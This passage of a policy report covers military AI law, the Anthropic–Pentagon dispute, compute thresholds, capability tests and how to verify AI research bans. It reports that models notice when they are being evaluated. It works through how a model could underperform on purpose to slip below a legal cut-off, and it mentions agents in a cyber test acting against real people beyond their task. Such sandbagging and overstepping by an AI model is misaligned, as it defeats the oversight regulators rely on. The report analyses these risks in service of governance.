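| Article 36 | Binds parties to the protocol | Determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances | The same government |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Test the weapon, allow for human judgement, get senior approval | Pentagon officials, who report to Congress |
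| Political Declaration | None | Review weapons legally, train staff, test systems, and be able to switch them off | Nobody |
| 2026 summit text | None | Keep humans responsible, set clear chains of command, share information on oversight | Nobody |

The voluntary texts may still serve as a model for a defence ministry that has no policy of its own. They are weak evidence that powerful states will restrain themselves, because the United States did not sign the latest one.

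### Why civil AI laws exempt armies

The AI Act's exemption for military and national security systems, in Article 2(3), covers private companies as well as ministries. The EU's founding treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Act's preamble calls international law "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. If the police borrow an army's surveillance system, though, the Act applies to it.

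The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) of the treaty excludes national defence because the organisation's 1949 statute gives it no role in defence. California's S.B. 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a state could hardly regulate the US armed forces anyway.

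Each exemption makes sense by itself, but together they exclude from enacted AI laws the uses that campaigners want to regulate first. An employer in Paris will soon need to meet detailed requirements before using software to rank job applicants, but the AI Act does not cover software that ranks people for an air strike. EU lawmakers left such software to international law, and the states resisting a treaty want to leave it to national policy.

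### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Some of the most specific limits on military AI in the United States have come from a company's terms of sale. Anthropic let the Pentagon use its Claude models for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed.

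In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract.

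On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The court later pointed out that he was threatening to label the company a danger to national security while also treating it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

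The Pentagon then issued two formal designations under different statutes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that this is why the dispute went to two courts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, wrote the Pentagon's main justification, warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a research group close to the administration, Thayer (2026) made the case more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier reserving control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. That seems a good reason to buy from someone else, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to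 the military.

Judge Rita Lin in California largely agreed with Anthropic on 27 August, ruling that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The statute before her concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and she found no basis for thinking Anthropic would. Undisputed evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

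Four weeks later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, under a 2018 law on supply chain security. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. A model can refuse a task because of its training, even if its maker has no access to it, as Claude did in 2025 when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version. But testing before deployment should find many such refusals, and the Pentagon does its own testing.

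On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided whether to do so as of late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it will probably agree, because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon had already planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

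### What contracts can and cannot do

The Pentagon easily found replacements. Seven companies accepted "any lawful use" on classified networks, according to Claw Times, which cites The Guardian: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection AI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reports that Google and xAI had earlier removed some restrictions built into their models.

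OpenAI maintains that it kept the same limits as Anthropic and protected them better. According to its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and with security-cleared staff involved. It can therefore check how the military uses them, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude and had no technical means of enforcing its terms. OpenAI also says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these would need a model on the weapon itself. This is less certain, because a model in the cloud could choose targets and send them to a drone before launch, though OpenAI's software might catch this.

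The contract's wording gives less protection. It permits "all lawful purposes" and bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, so the clause does not rule out weapons that strike without that approval.

OpenAI says its contract with the Pentagon locks in the laws and policies of February 2026. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) disagree in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* They argue that "lawful" means lawful when the military uses the system, and that the published terms describe the Pentagon's directive without making it a lasting obligation, so the limit would loosen if the Pentagon relaxed its policy.

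They also cite Supreme Court cases, including one from 1911 in which a railway could stop honouring free lifetime passes after Congress banned them. These cases are less useful for their argument. They show that a contract cannot permit what Congress later forbids, but the worry here is that the government will permit more. A company can sell on stricter terms than the law sets, as Anthropic did with its two flat prohibitions. The problem with OpenAI's contract is mostly how its lawyers worded it. (In March OpenAI added firmer language against deliberate surveillance of Americans.)

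Even if a contract is well worded, the company's main remedy when the Pentagon breaks it is to stop supplying the model, and a competitor can then take over. The public also cannot easily check the terms. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained by suing, but the government had blacked out the entire section on system oversight in OpenAI's classified agreement. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that other documents showed the Pentagon had asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts and that the final contract had no such provision.

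One advantage of contracts over legislation is speed. A supplier that learns its model is unreliable can restrict its use in the next agreement without waiting for Congress. But a statute would cover every supplier, including any willing to sell without limits, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by changing vendors. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced such a bill, the AI Guardrails Act, in March 2026. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation and from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and would keep AI from launching nuclear weapons.

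### Evidence from recent wars

If autonomy spares civilians and existing law restrains armies, there should be evidence of both from recent wars. The public evidence is limited, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

The most favourable figures come from Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that drones able to steer themselves to a target hit it 70 to 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 percent for manually controlled drones. A unit would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, and fewer would crash in unintended places. But the estimate relies heavily on information from people in Ukraine's armed forces and drone industry, and it does not measure harm to civilians. A person still picks the target for most of these drones, so they are not autonomous weapons in the usual sense.

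Human control has not reliably protected civilians either. UN monitors found that short-range drones caused more civilian casualties in Ukraine in January 2025 than any other weapon, and such drones are typically flown by pilots watching live video. The Intercept cites an August 2026 New York Times report that fully autonomous drones have since appeared in combat. There seem to be no public figures on how often autonomous drones hit civilians, so nobody outside the armies can compare them with piloted ones.

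The most worrying account concerns Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about a system called Lavender. The officers said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that they often spent about 20 seconds on each target, and that a sample check had found errors in roughly 10 percent of cases. At those rates, about 3,700 people would be on the list by mistake, and one officer could approve the whole list in about 206 hours. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said that analysts check each target independently. Outsiders can't verify either account, and the figures don't include how many of the wrongly marked people the army attacked.

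There is even less evidence from the war in Iran. The Intercept recounts a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report that US forces had used Claude there, including for "target identification". An American air strike on the first day of the war killed 120 schoolchildren. Amodei, when asked, said he did not know whether Claude had played a part. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models, but it is not evidence that AI caused the deaths.

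This evidence does not show that a treaty would have saved lives in Gaza or Iran. According to both the army and the officers, people approved the targets in Gaza, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon and the ICRC's proposal would not cover it. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 would not apply to a similar American system either. But the evidence weakens the case for trusting governments to police themselves, because they hold the records that would show whether their policies work and have published very little. A rule that requires only human approval of each strike would also allow the person approving it to spend just 20 seconds looking at the target.

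## Can a law define which systems are dangerous?

Every rule on AI, from a reporting duty to a criminal ban, must specify which facts about a system or its developer make the rule apply. For an autonomous weapon, the rule can specify what the weapon does once a soldier activates it. General-purpose models are harder to classify by what they do, because a model that can find flaws in a bank's software can also write the bank's letters to customers. A statute that covered "dangerous models" without defining them would leave each company to decide whether it had built one.

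Lawmakers mostly choose among four triggers, and each makes mistakes in both directions.

| Trigger | What it catches wrongly | What it misses | How a developer can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models with modest abilities | Smaller models built with better methods | Train a small model on a large one's answers |
| Measured capability | Models that mostly help defenders | Abilities that nobody tests for | Suppress an ability for the test and restore it later |
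| Size or spending | Rich companies with ordinary models | New laboratories with little revenue | Move the work to a separate company |
| Intended use | Simple tools in sensitive fields | General-purpose models, and agents that exceed their task | Declare a harmless purpose |

### Compute thresholds and recent models

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ training operations. S.B. 53, the RAISE Act and President Biden's revoked executive order set theirs at 10²⁶. A company can calculate this number before training starts, when there is no finished model to test.

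Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts all three assumptions on which a compute threshold rests: that someone can measure compute reliably, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will keep doing so.

DeepSeek's V3, from December 2024, is a good test of the second assumption. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives

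6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and about 3 percent of the American one. The largest Llama 3.1 model used more than 11 times as much, yet V3 beat it on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported. The AI Act's threshold would cover Llama but not V3, the stronger model by those results.

Some leading American models now fall below the American line too. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. According to the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include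 the later stages of training. One commenter there notes that the biggest models, Fable and Mythos, could still be above the line, since Kaplan said only "most".

This matters in California because *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If any Claude model exceeds that threshold, Anthropic must publish a safety framework, but it doesn't have to publish a report on each new model below the threshold. According to a California Assembly analysis, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by excluding models below the threshold and removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition. They also wrote in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk.

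### What efficiency gains do to a threshold

Ho and colleagues estimated in December 2025, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, that training methods become about six times as efficient each year. (MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate of threefold.) At the sixfold rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take

10²⁶ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in one year

10²⁶ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in two years

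It would fall below even the EU threshold in about 15 months, or in 25 months at the threefold rate. A legislature could keep its threshold fixed or lower it each year to keep up. The costs below assume H100 chips at $2 an hour, running at half their peak speed.

| | Today | In one year | In two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations needed today to match a run at the fixed threshold | 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |
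| Threshold lowered to follow one ability | 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Cost of a run at the lowered threshold | $110 million | $19 million | $3.1 million |

With a fixed threshold, companies can use better training methods to build increasingly capable models without triggering the law. A threshold that falls over time soon reaches small developers, as MIRI's figures also implied, and it catches developers who still use older methods. Someone who repeated Llama 3.1's training with Meta's 2024 methods would exceed the threshold in a year, with a model far weaker than the ones legislators had in mind. Officials would also have to guess how fast to lower the threshold. If they lowered it sixfold a year when methods improved only threefold, it would be four times too low after two years.

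Some experts want to raise thresholds instead. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU move to 10²⁶ and review the figure periodically. A threshold meant to cover only the few leading developers has to rise with the largest training runs, which Ansari reports have doubled in size about every six months. If legislators are worried about one ability, such as guiding an amateur through making a virus, the threshold has to fall as methods improve. Starting from 10²⁶, the two thresholds would be nearly 600 times apart after two years.

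Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to settle their goal before choosing a threshold, and the order matters. They also want governments to be able to change both the number and what it measures. The European Commission can amend its threshold without new legislation. California's technology department can recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, as one basis for common limits among companies. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its main training run. It falls when methods improve as well as when a company uses more chips, so it avoids the biggest fault of a compute threshold. But loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve problems, so two models with the same loss could differ a lot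 in how well they hack. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

### Testing for the ability itself

The federal scheme under order 14409 tests cyber capability directly with a classified benchmark. In a typical cyber test, officials give a model software that contains flaws, let it try to find and exploit them, and compare its success rate with a cut-off. The result doesn't depend on how many operations were used to train the model, so an efficient small model can't go undetected as it would under a compute threshold.

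Keeping the benchmark secret stops developers from training a model on the answers, or training it to fail. But a company then can't predict whether the scheme will cover its next model. Publishing the kinds of task and the cut-off, while keeping the tasks themselves secret, would solve much of this problem.

A cut-off is also easy to set too low. Every model that Anthropic tested in June could write the exploit that had worried the Commerce Department, so a law that used this ability as its cut-off would apply to all of them.

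Capability tests come late, too. Developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). By then a thief may have copied the weights. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October (AISI, 2026, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*).

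The most worrying weakness is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

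A model would have to perform worse than it could to escape a capability trigger, and AISI's 96 percent figure is not evidence that Mythos did. AISI was testing the model's behavior rather than its capabilities, and a model that wonders whether it is in a test may still behave exactly as it would have anyway. The figure does mean that officials can no longer assume a model takes a test for real work.

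A model just above a legal cut-off can fall below it by doing slightly worse on the test than it could. Suppose the law covers any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks. A model able to solve 60 percent that deliberately failed a fifth of those would score 48 percent and fall outside the law. If officials thought a model might hide up to a fifth of its ability, they could lower the cut-off to 40 percent, but they would then have to examine more harmless models. They could also briefly train the model on similar tasks before testing it, which makes ability harder to hide, or compare its scores with what it does in ordinary use.

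These remedies may get harder to apply. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's finding, concludes that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than expected. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

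### Size, spending and purpose

Company accounts are much easier to check than a model's abilities, and harder to fake. They also stay useful when methods improve. But a company's finances are only loosely related to how dangerous its systems are. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without releasing a product, so a revenue test like the one in S.B. 53 would not have applied to it. A developer that gives its models away may also have little revenue.

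Lawmakers can add more measures. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in annual research spending and 500 employees, alongside revenue, compute and a test of capability. The first two would have covered Safe Superintelligence. But dollar thresholds need updating as much as compute thresholds do. The vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (California Legislature) included a $10 million threshold for the cost of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and would have adjusted its dollar amounts for inflation every year. That would normally have raised them, while the cost of reaching any given ability was falling fast.

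Defining dangerous systems by their intended use works best where the harm depends on the setting. A program that ranks loan applicants can discriminate whether it took 10²⁶ operations or ran on a laptop. The AI Act's high-risk category therefore looks largely at the purpose the provider states in its instructions and marketing. This gives companies a reason to write "not for hiring decisions" on a product that employers will obviously use for hiring, although a customer who changes the purpose to a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. Intended use is of little help with agents. OpenAI described the agents' tasks in the RubyGems incident as benign, and collecting public information from council websites does sound harmless.

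Rules on research need another definition, since there may be no finished model to measure. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose treating a company's computing as capabilities work unless it fits a listed exception, such as narrow safety research. They would rather restrict some harmless work than allow harmful work, because companies will relabel whatever they can as exempt. That seems right for a cap on computing. They also treat experiments that need little computing as negligible, which is more doubtful if small experiments produce as many innovations as the work Scher cites suggests.

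### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these faults. Belfield calls compute a proxy that officials can use to decide which developers to examine more closely. Only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year, so the burden of regulation falls on those best able to bear it.

In a hypothetical year with 200 new models, five are dangerous, and 20 models exceed a threshold, including four of the dangerous ones. Examiners then have 20 models to study instead of 200. Missing the fifth dangerous model is a more serious problem than the 16 false alarms, which each require only one examination. Lowering the threshold until 40 models exceed it might catch the fifth, but would require 20 more examinations. Including those 20 extra models is a small burden if officials only run some tests on them, but a very large one if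 the models are banned. Governments can therefore set a low threshold for notification and a much higher one for requiring a licence.

A law that uses a compute threshold also needs a way to correct the threshold's errors. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as benchmark results or the number of users, and a company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk. S.B. 53 has no equivalent, so the EU's design is clearly better on this point.

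California may soon impose some duties on AI companies without first singling out dangerous systems. A state report announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state would still have to define "AI company" and decide whether a hospital that adapts a free model counts as one.

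Belfield conceded in 2024 that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for relying on compute. Kaplan's disclosure suggests that this has begun to happen. Compute is still a reasonable way to get early notice of the largest training runs, but it's now a poor basis for exempting a model from all examination.

Governments could check a trigger by testing a random sample of the models below it. If those models have the same dangerous abilities as the ones above it, the trigger is set in the wrong place. In similar comparisons, AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A trigger that covers a dangerous closed model in January should therefore cover an open one by about August.

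Incident records would help too, but only if developers also had to report incidents involving models below the law's threshold. Otherwise the law would appear to cover every dangerous system, because incidents involving the ones it missed would go unreported.

Another useful sign of evasion would be many models just under the threshold, like the chips that Nvidia designed to fit beneath each export limit. Anthropic's figures don't show that pattern so far. In many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶ operations, according to the passage that backslashN quotes, and a company trying to dodge the law would have little reason to stay so far below the threshold. But outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to tell them. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check the compute figures that developers report.

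## Can a government detect violations?

Governments need evidence beyond a company's own reports to catch it misreporting its training compute or not reporting at all. There is plenty of such evidence for some activities and almost none for others.

### What leaves a trace

Chip factories are the easiest to find, because few companies can make frontier chips or the machines and fast memory they need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that a secret factory for frontier chips would currently be too big and complicated to build. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they leave the known factories.

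Finding the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to an owner but located the buildings housing only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large buildings. Even after more tracing, perhaps a million chips would be unaccounted for, some of them presumably smuggled, which is enough for ten clusters of 100,000.

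Large data centres are conspicuous because of their heat. A building with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs tall cooling towers, which look odd on a site of only 2,000 square metres. A building with 1,000 chips can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to do three jobs, assuming each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 percent of an H100's peak speed.

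| H100 chips | Power | 10²¹ operations | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 25 seconds | 7 hours | 29 days | Usually |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 minutes | 3 days | 290 days | Usually |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 42 minutes | 29 days | 8 years | Rarely |
| 100 | 100 kW | 7 hours | 290 days | 79 years | No |
| 8 | 8 kW | 3.6 days | 10 years | 990 years | No |

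The last column depends heavily on one test, in which software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips could be deliberately concealed.

Doing 10²⁶ operations in a month takes 100,000 chips and as much electricity as a small city uses, so the American thresholds are fairly easy to police. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and 1,000 chips in an ordinary-looking building can do that many in a month. If better training methods force governments to lower their thresholds, detection will get much harder.

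Officials who know about a data centre still have to distinguish training runs from other work. Ansari reports that software can do this with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A developer could also split a run among cloud providers. One analysis found that the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could have been divided this way into 58 jobs, each too small to attract attention.

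### Small experiments and big ones

Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is the source of Scher's figure that researchers developed about half the methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Barnett examined 36 methods and estimated from the original papers how much computation each took to develop. About half took fewer than 10²¹ operations in total. All the training runs in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer add up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s could perform in three and a half hours.

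Training runs are far easier to find than research. A single run of 10²⁶ operations uses as much computing as 100,000 experiments of 10²¹ operations each. A cluster of eight chips draws about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, and Scher, a colleague of Barnett's at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. An idea that nobody has tested yet leaves no trace outside the researcher's head and notes.

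Barnett counted only the experiments in the published papers, so his figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests on bigger models. The hardware requirements are also rising. If the trend continues, the typical new method in 2028 will take about 1,000 H100s to develop, though a cluster of that size would also be hard to find by satellite.

The usual reply is that many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) provide some figures to support this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold gain for small models. Most of the gain they could explain came from two changes that help more as models grow: the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM, and a better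 way to divide computing between a bigger model and more training text.

The second of these shows how small experiments can mislead. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing the computing, but it was wrong, partly because their models were so small. Other researchers corrected it in 2022, but a secret laboratory with eight chips might have followed the wrong rule for much longer.

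But the same paper's experiments give a reason for doubt. They used models with at most 29 million parameters, more than 10,000 times smaller than the largest Llama 3.1, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM still grew from 8-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Someone with a few chips could have spotted that trend. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that researchers may have found methods that favour large scale because companies kept buying more chips. If chips were scarce, researchers would presumably look for methods that suit small clusters.

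So the need to test at scale helps a government catch a project that is close to building a frontier model, since the project must eventually use a lot of chips. It helps much less in stopping a group from collecting promising ideas for years and testing them only at the end.

### Scher's 28 mechanisms

Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* examines how countries could check compliance with a ban on such research. He considers three kinds of violator. The first is a government running a secret project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The second is a known company, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that mostly obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, who would probably make slow progress unless they found a new approach. He lists 28 verification mechanisms in four groups.

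Eight of them are ways to find secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US securities regulator does. It offers them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family. International inspectors could search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows such searches and gives countries no right to refuse them, though no country has requested one. Police could run sting operations, for example by posing as a secret project that wants to rent chips.

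Twelve mechanisms monitor organisations that have declared themselves. An AI system could read all of a company's code and experiment logs and alert inspectors only to likely violations, so that most trade secrets stay private. Auditors could work full-time inside the company, as federal inspectors have done at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. Outsiders could also test the company's models for unexplained improvements, which would suggest that someone was still doing research.

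Five mechanisms check what known chips are doing. Inspectors could review the code for each training run to see whether it uses a new method. This would catch a laboratory that developed the method in secret and then needed a large, monitored cluster to apply it. Software could also read people's exchanges with AI models to find anyone using them for banned research.

The remaining three try to keep dangerous tools from spreading. Countries could stop developers from building models that are good at AI research, perhaps by limiting code to 5 percent of the training data. They could also secure the weights of any that already exist, and keep unpublished methods secret. Scher admits that these measures are not verification in the usual sense, but they would give other countries more confidence that nobody was cheating.

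Code reviews and auditors should work fairly well on companies, which have offices, payrolls and a lot to lose, but they can't detect projects that inspectors don't know exist. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably work best for those. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, agree that whistleblower programmes could start soon, but say their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of the accomplices.

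The number of people matters a lot. Suppose each person on a secret project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87 percent

With 20 people, it is only 18 percent. A government that replaced most of its researchers with AI agents would therefore be much safer from whistleblowers. This is close to Scher's biggest worry. At present a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, and he thinks there are at most tens of thousands of these experts. Once AI can do the research, a secret project will need only the chips.

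Scher has other doubts about the methods he lists. Scientists have not established that lie detectors are reliable for screening, and several of the checks on chips need years of development. A government could use the same powers to spy on critics or suppress legitimate research, and some versions would be quite intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' work devices. Overall, he remains uncertain how easy verification would be, which seems right given how few of these methods anyone has tried on AI research.

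### Checks on the chips themselves

Many proposals would get the evidence from the chips. Ansari's taxonomy of April 2026 rates 20 mechanisms, including some that rely on records or inspectors instead of new hardware.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, power meters, visits by inspectors |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Locating a chip by timing its replies, a registry of chips, identity checks on cloud customers |
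| Designed, but with no working prototype | A tamper-resistant counter of operations, proof of training, a remote off-switch |
| Only an idea | A lock that stops a large training run until several governments approve it |

The location check is probably the most useful near-term check. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with that chip's secret key, and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer comes back within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. Relaying the signal would only add delay and make a smuggled chip seem further away, though stealing the key would defeat the check. A few dozen servers would be enough, and they would cost less than $1 million in total over several years.

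Existing chips have some of the features needed for more ambitious checks. The H100 counts its own operations, but the counters are for debugging, and an owner who controls the chip's low-level software could probably tamper with them. The H100 can also prove which approved software it started with and protect a computation from the machine's owner. Ansari reports that this protection doesn't yet work across many chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

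Proof of training would let inspectors check a declared run without watching it. The company saves copies of the model at regular intervals, with a record of the data it used in between. Inspectors pick some intervals at random, rerun them on computers that both sides trust, and check whether each rerun produces the next saved copy. If 5 percent of the intervals were false, checking 60 would have about a 95 percent chance of exposing at least one. Nobody has yet made this method secure and efficient enough for a frontier run.

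It also can't reveal a run that the company never declared. Baker and colleagues suggest using power meters to detect such runs. If the declared jobs explain only 70 percent of the work implied by the chips' electricity use, the chips were probably also doing something else. Other devices could intercept the data that chips send each other and compare it with what the company says it ran. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial progress in research, someone determined could get around both the devices and the checks built into chips.

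The off-switch would consist of perhaps 10,000 tiny circuits scattered across a chip, taking up less than 1 percent of its area. Each would disable part of the chip unless it regularly received a new licence. The political problem may be worse than the technical one, because few countries would want to buy chips that the US government could turn off.

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work started in January 2027, it would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He thinks chipmaking may spread to more countries by some time between 2032 and 2036, which would make it harder to get every manufacturer to include the mechanisms. Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act, lawmakers can realistically expect little more than a location check for the next few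 years.

### Who chose the target?

A change to a weapon's software can be even harder to detect than a small experiment. A remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one may have the same airframe, camera, computer and radio. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) warned that turning one into the other could be as simple as throwing a software switch.

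The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Software gives off no such signal. A Future Society brief on African buyers points out that even armies that buy AI-enabled weapons often can't independently check what the software does.

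Inspectors could ask to read the code. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, proposes limiting them to the part of the drone that fires the weapon, so the army could keep the rest secret. They would trace where that part's commands come from, and the drone would pass only if the order to fire could come only from a human operator. Inspectors have visited European bases to count tanks for decades, but reading the firing software is still only a proposal. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, thinks armies would find this inspection far too intrusive and could load different software soon after the inspectors left. He considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone can't attack by itself.

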